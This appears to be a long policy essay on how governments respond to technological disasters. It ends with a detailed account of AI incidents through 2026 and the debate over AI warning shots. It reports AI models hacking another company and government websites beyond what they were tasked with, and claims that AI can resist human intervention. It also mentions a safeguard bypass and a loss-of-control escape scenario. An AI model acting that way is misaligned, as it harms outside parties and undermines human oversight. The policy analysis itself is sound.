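The most detailed comparison of technological and financial crises is *Policy Shock*, in which Balleisen and colleagues collected ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in industrialised democracies. They concluded that a crisis can reveal new evidence about a risk or change which risks people consider acceptable. The responses in their cases ranged from cosmetic to structural.

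In a 2014 presentation of the project, Balleisen suggested that change is more likely to be significant than cosmetic when the government already has a stake in proposals that opponents had blocked, when there are clear villains and victims, when similar crises follow one another, and when people see the failed system as similar to their own. The last condition fits Fukushima well, since Germans and Americans disagreed about how closely Japanese reactors resembled theirs. But the list is long enough to explain almost any outcome afterwards, and nobody has yet used it to predict one.

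He also estimated that the process often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and rules take time to write. By that estimate, 2026 is early to judge East Palestine's effect on policy.

The project recommends permanent investigating agencies, and Balleisen's models for them were the NTSB and the Dutch Safety Board. He wanted them to have legal powers to investigate, enough money, and a duty to check whether anyone acts on their recommendations. He also advised governments to consider every available type of policy, ask whether a remedy creates new risks, and plan a later review.

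A permanent body would not ensure that its recommendations were followed. The NTSB had promoted automatic train control for decades before Congress required it, and Cantwell complained in 2025 that many of the agency's recommendations from East Palestine had not been carried out.

### Whether hurried reform is bad reform

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks crises are a poor time to write laws. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. President Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, and only three members of Congress voted against the final bill. In a 2005 article, Romano reviewed research on several of the act's provisions, such as the ban on auditors selling certain other services to the companies they audit. She concluded that most studies had found no benefit. Legislators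 had taken the provisions from advocates who had wanted them for years, much as Kingdon would expect.

In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) she extended the argument to Dodd-Frank. Legislators in a crisis have to act before they understand its causes, and their mistakes last because laws are hard to repeal. She proposes that crisis laws expire after a fixed number of years unless Congress, which would know more by then, reviews them and votes to keep them.

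John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued against giving financial reforms an expiry date in a 2012 article on the politics of Dodd-Frank. Investors and taxpayers are numerous and badly organised, while banks are few and pay lobbyists all year round. In his view, only a crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks' resistance. Attention then fades and regulators relax, a cycle he calls the "regulatory sine curve". An expiry date would force reformers to win a second vote when they were weakest.

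Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about whether it is more common for bad laws to survive, as Romano expects, or for good ones to erode, as Coffee does. Dodd-Frank gives Coffee some support, since Congress repealed most of one clause within five years and relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks within eight. The evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is more mixed than Romano's review suggested. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research in 2014 and found that companies' financial reports seemed to have improved, but that researchers could not firmly attribute the improvement to the law.

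The creation of the Department of Homeland Security supports Romano better. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new department. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the attacks exposed failures of intelligence, not of emergency management, which had worked reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon. The FBI and CIA, which could do more to prevent an attack, stayed outside the department. FEMA was too weak politically to resist the move. It lost its preparedness functions and got them back only after the failed response to Hurricane Katrina. He acknowledges that FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks, and Katrina might have overwhelmed a better agency too.

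How quickly Congress acts after a disaster doesn't always show how carefully it has considered a measure. It took more than a year to create the department, but it passed the train control mandate 19 days after Chatsworth using bills it had already debated. Bills drafted before a disaster can still be wrong, though.

TSA's pipeline security directives expire after about a year unless the agency renews them. Companies complained that the July 2021 directive prescribed methods that suited office computers better than pipeline controls. When it came up for renewal a year later, TSA rewrote it to specify results and let companies choose their methods. This is close to what Romano hoped expiry dates would do.

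The other programme required plants that held dangerous chemicals to secure them against terrorists. Congress created it in 2006 with an expiry date and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, which the chemical industry supported, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. TSA could renew its own rule, but the chemical programme needed Congress to act by a deadline.

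An expiry date is therefore safer for an agency's emergency rule than for a statute. For a statute, Congress could instead require a public review, with the law staying in force unless Congress votes to change it. Romano could fairly object that legislators ignore most reviews, but an ignored review does less harm than accidentally ending a programme that almost everyone supports.

### What makes a reform last

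FEMA's Project Impact, started in 1997 to help towns reduce damage before disasters struck, was easy to end. When an earthquake hit Washington State in February 2001, supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended it that year anyway, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million. According to Birkland, FEMA could end the programme because it had begun as an executive initiative with no mandate from Congress, and because few local people fought for it. It was also too new to have much evidence of success.

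A statute would have given Project Impact more protection and made the offshore drilling agencies harder to merge. Separate funding also helps a reform last, but usually less than its designers hope. The Superfund programme for cleaning up hazardous waste had dedicated taxes on oil and chemicals, which expired at the end of 1995 and were not fully restored by Congress until 2022. The programme survived on general revenue, but had to compete for it every year. Congress also cut the consumer finance bureau's separate funding in 2025.

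A policy is harder to reverse when it has a constituency, meaning people who would notice its loss and organise against it. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they change who has a stake in the policy and lead people to make investments that depend on it. Disaster relief has a constituency in every county that has received a payment, while safety inspections rarely have one except among workers and the families of victims.

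Rules that require new equipment are harder to repeal once companies have bought it. After shipowners had bought double-hulled tankers and railroads had installed train control, repeal could not return the money, and companies that had paid had reason to oppose letting new competitors avoid the cost. This helps keep the equipment in place but does less to ensure that it is maintained. It also protects expensive mistakes, because train control would be nearly as hard to remove if its critics were right that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

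## What has followed AI incidents up to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test of their hacking ability, although nobody had told them to attack it. The break-in was closer to a warning shot than to a technological disaster as defined here, because the known harm was too small. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills that followed, and the main result was a set of voluntary promises by AI companies.

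### Rules and drafts from before July

The federal government already had some influence over AI companies. On June 2 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before their release. The order asked for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a previous draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier.

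The Commerce Department used a stronger power the same month. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on a new Anthropic model, and the department responded by barring foreign nationals from that model and one other. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had in effect taken two leading models off the market, without a new statute, until it lifted the controls later in June.

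Congress also had drafts to work from. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. On June 4, 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also preempt state laws on the development of AI models.

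The draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and defined a catastrophic risk as one of death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The same three figures had already appeared in the law on advanced AI that California passed in September 2025. This is good evidence that the draft borrowed them, because two drafters would be unlikely to choose all three independently. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

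### Congress from July to September

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

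The bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could answer that a model attacking another company is no longer being tested, but the wording is ambiguous. The June draft fits the event better, because it would have required developers to explain how they manage the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it evades oversight. The mismatch suggests that Lieu and Moran wrote much of their bill before they knew what had happened, though only dated drafts could confirm this.

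Congress paid more attention in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke out. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that these warnings had revived existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill and cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites. The bill was almost a year old, so they were using new events to argue for a remedy they already favoured, much as Kingdon would expect.

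The most ambitious proposal came from two Republican senators, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and a Democratic senator, Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of their draft. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should hold or who should run the safety tests.

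*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but they did not. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves, and signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill.

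Two smaller bills failed on the Senate floor. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and did not get it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). At the end of the month, a Republican objection blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, for an AI safety board (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

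### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but sets no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding".

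Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, drafted the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson there and got the idea from their conversation. He sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gathered support for it, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting, but neither company signed.

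The signers disagreed about what the accord committed them to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same phrase. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so its text is compatible with either reading.

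The lack of agreement between the parties is enough to explain why the Senate bill stopped, even without the accord. Cruz and Klobuchar had described their talks as stalled before anyone signed it. Johnson had announced a White House meeting with AI executives two weeks earlier, so the prospect of a deal may also have reduced the pressure on senators.

The accord relies on promises, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did, but it includes outside auditors from the start. This may not help much, since researchers found no significant effect on accidents when Responsible Care added such auditors. The accord also lacks the backing of a regulator and an insurer, which INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, has. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use its ban on unfair and deceptive practices against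 AI companies. A company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might face such a case, but nobody has tested this.

### Liability, auditors and a new Congress

Hawley held a hearing on AI hacking the day after the accord. On October 1, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

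CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. Like the aviation and pipeline regulators in earlier cases, the FTC used its existing powers rather than wait for new legislation.

In early December the administration added dates to the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each of the six companies is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company will check itself against standards it sets.

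Democrats won the House in November's elections and will control it from January. They have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there. He told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his kill switch bill before the current session ends. Kennedy was more pessimistic in September. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted him as saying that any AI bill would probably be impossible even after the elections.

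| Measure | Origin of the text | Main remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025, before the break-in | Energy Department tests of advanced AI | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Discussion draft of June 2026, before the break-in | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports; limits on state laws | Pending; Trahan proposes to keep stricter state laws |
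| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Power to order a shutdown | In a House committee |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Reported in September 2026; builds on a bill from the previous Congress | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Talks stalled before the elections |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Introduced around October 1, 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced |

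Supporters of these bills disagree about preemption, as supporters of oil spill legislation did for fourteen years. Lieu accepts federal rules as a floor, which would let states be stricter, but not as a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, set a ceiling on several subjects when Obernolte and Trahan introduced it. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep the more protective state laws, but the new bill text had not been published by the end of the month.

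### Four accounts and their remedies

OpenAI gave the narrowest account of the break-in. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it a "significant security incident" that happened during an evaluation. If the only problem was weak safeguards in a test, the company can strengthen them itself, and OpenAI promised to do so.

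Lieu said that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and even resist human intervention, so the government needs the power to switch them off. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Hawley treated AI agents as products and argued that a company that recklessly makes one should pay if the agent shuts down a hospital or a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's point at the hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Ohm therefore recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or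 not it was careless. In Stone's terms, the facts look more like an inadvertent story than the intentional one on which hacking law is based.

The fourth account was about the race with China. Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead, and Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee, also stressed competition. This account concerns the harm a remedy would do, not the cause of the break-in, and the policy that goes with it is to let companies police themselves. A legislator could believe that the models were out of control and still vote against a shutdown power because of competition with China, which may be why arguments about the cause changed so few votes.

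The security-lapse account became harder to defend as more incidents emerged. By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. One badly protected test could explain a single break-in, but several break-ins suggest a more general problem. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before, which supports Hawley's claim of recklessness more than Lieu's claim about control. The second 737 MAX crash similarly undermined the pilot-error account. In that case official investigators had the wreckage and flight data, whereas much of what the public knows about the AI incidents comes from the companies responsible.

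### Chatbots and the deaths of minors

Courts and state governments have done more about chatbots that harm children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product for some of her claims. So the idea of treating AI as a faulty product had some success in court more than a year before Hawley proposed a federal law on hacking based on it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

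California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a ban on children's use of the chatbots. The technology industry had opposed the stricter bill, so the incumbents avoided its tighter restrictions but not regulation altogether.

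In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general also warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. That November, Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations. Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism noted the lawsuits but did not establish that they had caused the bankruptcy. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. When a buyer won the platform at auction in December, Character.AI said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

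This response had several advantages over the one to the break-in. A lawsuit needs only a plaintiff and a judge, while federal legislation usually needs 60 senators. The victims were children whose parents could speak for them, whereas the victim in July was a technology company. The remedies, such as crisis-line referrals and age limits, were also cheap and familiar. Even in Congress, child safety took priority over other AI issues, and Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI in the summer to concentrate on child safety bills.

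The state laws could also survive federal preemption. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models but not laws on how people use them, so California's chatbot law would probably have stayed in force. That law has been in effect only since January 2026, so it may be too early to tell whether it protects children.

### The school strike in Minab

The deadliest of the three events has the least certain connection to AI. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven, an American targeting system built by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

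Outlook India reported in September that Palantir maintains no evidence shows its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei maintained a human makes the final decision and said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Each explanation points to a different reform. If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs to check its target lists more often, whether or not it uses AI. If officers relied too heavily on the software, the military might need to limit how fast they may approve targets or impose a stricter duty to check them. Both causes could also have contributed, since an old record does more damage when a system processes a thousand targets in a day and leaves people little time to check each one. The Pentagon holds the evidence that could distinguish between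 these explanations, but it would also bear the blame.

The 2026 bills on hacking, testing and liability do not address military targeting. The Three Mile Island accident led to a public inquiry within months, although it had no detectable effect on health. The number of deaths therefore predicts the response to AI incidents no better than it did for reactor and mine accidents.

### The four views after five months

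The view that incumbents decide the response fits the accord best. The head of a company covered by the accord wrote the first draft, and the text sets no penalty for breaking it. But the accord came at the height of public alarm, when companies should do worst according to Culpepper's theory. Trump's opposition to regulation probably explains why they did not. Companies had a sympathetic president to deal with, and reformers needed a majority large enough to override a veto. The industry was also not united. Anthropic's chief executive wanted slower development, and OpenAI said it supported federal legislation that would raise the safety standard.

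Many proposals were ready, but none has yet become law, just as none did after the oil spills of the 1970s. The accord also counts against the view, since Zuckerberg put it together in about a week while more detailed texts were available. However, its contents were not entirely new, since seven AI companies had promised President Biden in 2023 to have their systems tested internally and externally before release. If Congress legislates, that will be a stronger test of the view, because the June draft and the testing bill would have a long head start over any new text.

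Technology explains little of the policy response so far. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June showed that a company can cut off a model running on its own computers, but Congress has not required companies to be able to do this. A shutdown mechanism would be less useful against software running on machines the developer does not control. Testing is less ready than shutdown, and the Senate negotiators who disagreed over who should do it were partly disagreeing about whose tests to trust.

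No single remedy has prevailed, and one reason may be that there is still no agreed account of the cause. Hawley's conduct gives the framing view some support. He already had a testing bill, but after the hacking incidents he wrote a second bill whose remedy matched his account of AI as a faulty product. But the parties were so divided in September that even agreement on the cause might not have led to a single remedy.

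It is too early to conclude that the warning led to nothing. The Oil Pollution Act and the aircraft certification reform each took Congress well over a year to pass. Five months after the break-in, the companies' first deadlines had not arrived, the FTC was still investigating, and the new House, which will have different leaders, had not yet met. Datoc and Sivak report that Maria Cantwell, who opposes a light-touch approach and wants independent testing, was preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. She and Lieu will be able to bring bills forward, but they will need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

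## Whether a larger AI disaster would bring effective rules

The July 2026 break-in did little known harm, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to an AI disaster that killed hundreds of people or cut off a city's water. People who study AI policy disagree about that, partly because they want different things. Some would be satisfied with better testing and reporting. Others want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and a disaster could easily lead to new testing rules that still allow companies to build it.

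### The case for expecting a strong response

Optimists usually argue that AI risk seems abstract to voters and officials until they see somebody harmed. They cite Three Mile Island, after which support for new nuclear plants fell even though the accident had no detectable effect on health. Most people did not understand radiation, which seems to have made them more afraid. Optimists expect a similar reaction to an AI disaster, and think distrust of large technology companies would add to the alarm.

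Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, apply a version of this argument to international rules. They consider binding agreement close to impossible for now, because the United States does not want to restrain its own industry and China cannot accept outside inspection of its companies' models. A crisis could change that by forcing quick decisions and weakening whoever would normally block them, but they do not expect good rules to result unless governments have prepared.

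Other optimists doubt that a disaster is necessary. Oil spills and mine explosions did not threaten the politicians who had to respond, but a single AI accident might kill everyone. On this view, politicians who come to believe in that risk will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. Governments also took atomic bombs seriously before anyone had detonated one.

Events in September 2026 give this some support. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency" after warnings from Anthropic insiders, although no disaster had prompted the call. Twelve days later, legislators unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But Congress had passed nothing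 by December.

The history of the atomic bomb also counts against optimism about effective rules. Governments that understood the bomb's power early responded by building it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both endorsed disarmament but could not agree on terms, and they accumulated tens of thousands of warheads. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly brought powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, under their own control and deployed them. Frightened politicians might therefore take over advanced AI instead of stopping it.

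Some people worry that the response would go too far. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that one large disaster could stall American AI. It cited an analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. That figure probably overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before it happened in 1979.

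### The eight criteria

In 2026, sceptics who favour halting the most advanced AI development proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that would bring an effective response. They applied the criteria to several kinds of event, including a pandemic created with AI's help and an AI-run attack on critical infrastructure.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-aided pandemic | Attack on power, water or fuel |
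|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | AI already lets more people attempt dangerous work on pathogens | Such attacks happened before AI agents existed, though AI may also strengthen defences |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | A severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | AI agents already carry out most of the work in some hacking operations |
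| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if people lose a service they depend on |
| Sudden | The harm comes fast enough to create a shared moment | Yes | Doubtful if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Yes | Doubtful, because experts have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Hard to establish | Easier to establish |
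| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, because AI would probably help to find treatments | Doubtful, because people may want AI for defence or blame a foreign enemy |
| Response available | A workable policy exists and has well-placed supporters | Depends on preparation, not on the event | Depends on preparation, not on the event |

Attribution is the main difficulty with a pandemic. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and if AI were suspected of a role in a pandemic, investigators would have to establish both where the pathogen came from and whether AI had contributed. The company that ran the model might not have kept the conversations, or might prefer to hide them. A careful culprit could spread the work over several accounts or run a model on a private computer.

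If a disaster hit infrastructure, the sceptics worry more about what people would demand. The response to the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 supports them, because the US government's orders dealt only with the security of pipeline companies. An AI-run attack could similarly lead to better-protected water plants and no new duties for AI developers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist had tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, for instance, the companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed.

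Earlier incidents suggest that attention is hard to predict. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several that drew little response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations, and the main result in Washington was one hearing. Over the following winter, an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The essay suggests that the July break-in attracted more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. If so, companies can influence whether an incident is treated as a warning.

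The criteria may be too strict as a test of whether rules will follow. Rules followed the discovery of the ozone hole, although it was not sudden, and the 737 MAX crashes, although people at first blamed the pilots. Regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island, although the accident never produced enough hostility to stop nuclear power. The backlash criterion makes sense for someone who wants a halt, which requires people to turn against the technology, but rules on testing or security require much less opposition.

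### The view that preparation matters most

A third group thinks that the same disaster could lead to good rules, bad rules or none. Lawfare warns that after a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a government without technical staff and agreed procedures may only be able to crack down or accept the new model's role in society. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that American officials could foresee many of the trends behind past shocks but did not plan for their worst consequences.

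Some in this group stress the first 72 hours, when journalists and officials settle on an explanation. If an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals, early reports might blame a power cut in one and a faulty update in another. The older cases only modestly support this concern with speed, since the first official accounts did not last in Germany after Fukushima or after the Lion Air crash. Being ready to investigate seems more useful than offering the first explanation.

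### How well the older cases fit AI

The older cases may be most misleading about who holds the evidence. Air crash investigators can examine the wreckage, but AI companies hold most of the records of what their models did, and may not notice a problem. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently learned of the July break-in about a week late, when the victim described it publicly. It adds that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems.

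Finding the cause of an AI failure is also harder. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, after which NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to a particular wire near a leaking coolant line. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. This would make it difficult for lawmakers to require a specific repair, the way Congress required double hulls. Governments could still act without knowing the cause. Germany closed its reactors without finding a fault in them, and a law can hold a company liable for harm that nobody fully understands.

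AI also changes faster than rules do. The main well-control rule came six years after Deepwater Horizon. In that time, an AI developer could release several successors to the model that caused a disaster. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of those they had released. A rule written for one model's flaw would soon be out of date. Rules about results, reporting or access would last longer, and the pipeline regulator moved toward such rules when it rewrote its cybersecurity order.

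An AI disaster may also strengthen the case for using more AI. After Deepwater Horizon, better equipment for capping wells helped persuade the government to let drilling resume, but nobody suggested that more drilling would prevent spills. People do argue that using more AI would help prevent AI disasters. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, points out that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safety controls on commercial AI services blocked its analysis of the attack. It switched to a Chinese model and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka wants approved defenders to have fuller access to American models. His company sells AI software to military commands, as he acknowledges, but the problem he describes is real. A government could solve it without relaxing controls on developers, though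 the two policies would compete for attention.

### Rivalry between states

The economist David Tan gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that a frightening event would slow development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whichever caused it.

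A simplified version leaves out the cost of building the system. Let *p* be the chance that it works safely, *V* the winner's prize, *S* what the loser gets, and *D* each side's loss in a catastrophe. If the rival will deploy anyway, then:

gain from deploying first = [*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D*] − [*p* × *S* − (1 − *p*) × *D*] = *p* × (*V* − *S*)

*D* cancels out because waiting gives no protection from the other side's mistake. The result would therefore be the same even if a warning shot convinced both governments that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had thought. A warning shot that lowered *p* would reduce the gain from going first but not remove it.

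Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. Liability would make unsafe deployment costly for whoever chose it. In his two-player model, it must reach 2*D*, the combined loss of both sides. Sharing the prize would raise *S*, making winning less important. Neither measure would be easy to enforce against a government.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which both sides choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first, so fear of a larger catastrophe does help. The two models therefore differ in whether governments can still make their restraint depend on each other's. A disaster might help if it led governments to start checking each other's conduct, but not if it only made them more afraid.

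### When disasters have led to international agreements

The review of past warning shots lists five conditions that favour an international agreement: an existing institution with technical and diplomatic standing, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and an available solution. It credits DuPont's substitutes for CFCs with changing the company's position on the chemicals.

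Chernobyl met most of these conditions. In April 1986 a Soviet reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both Cold War blocs accepted, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months governments had negotiated two binding conventions, one on early notification and one on emergency assistance. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994.

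Other disasters led to weaker international agreements or none. Three Mile Island caused no harm abroad and led to no treaty. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

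Wilkinson and colleagues found that conditions for coordination were best in the 2008 financial crisis, when all the major economies suffered bank failures together and already had central banks and forums that could act. The WannaCry attack, another of their cases, may be a closer match for AI. In 2017 this malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led to stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms for states, a much weaker response than banks faced after 2008.

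AI currently meets few of the five conditions. No international body combines technical knowledge of AI with the atomic energy agency's standing, and the United States and China each see an advantage in leading in AI. But the conditions are a rough guide at best, because they are drawn from a handful of famous cases and partly overlap. For example, a clear cause makes it easier for governments to agree on their interests.

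Some disasters would also force governments to deal with one another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that an AI system that escaped control in one country could become established in others. Stopping it would require either cooperation or action on another state's territory without its permission.

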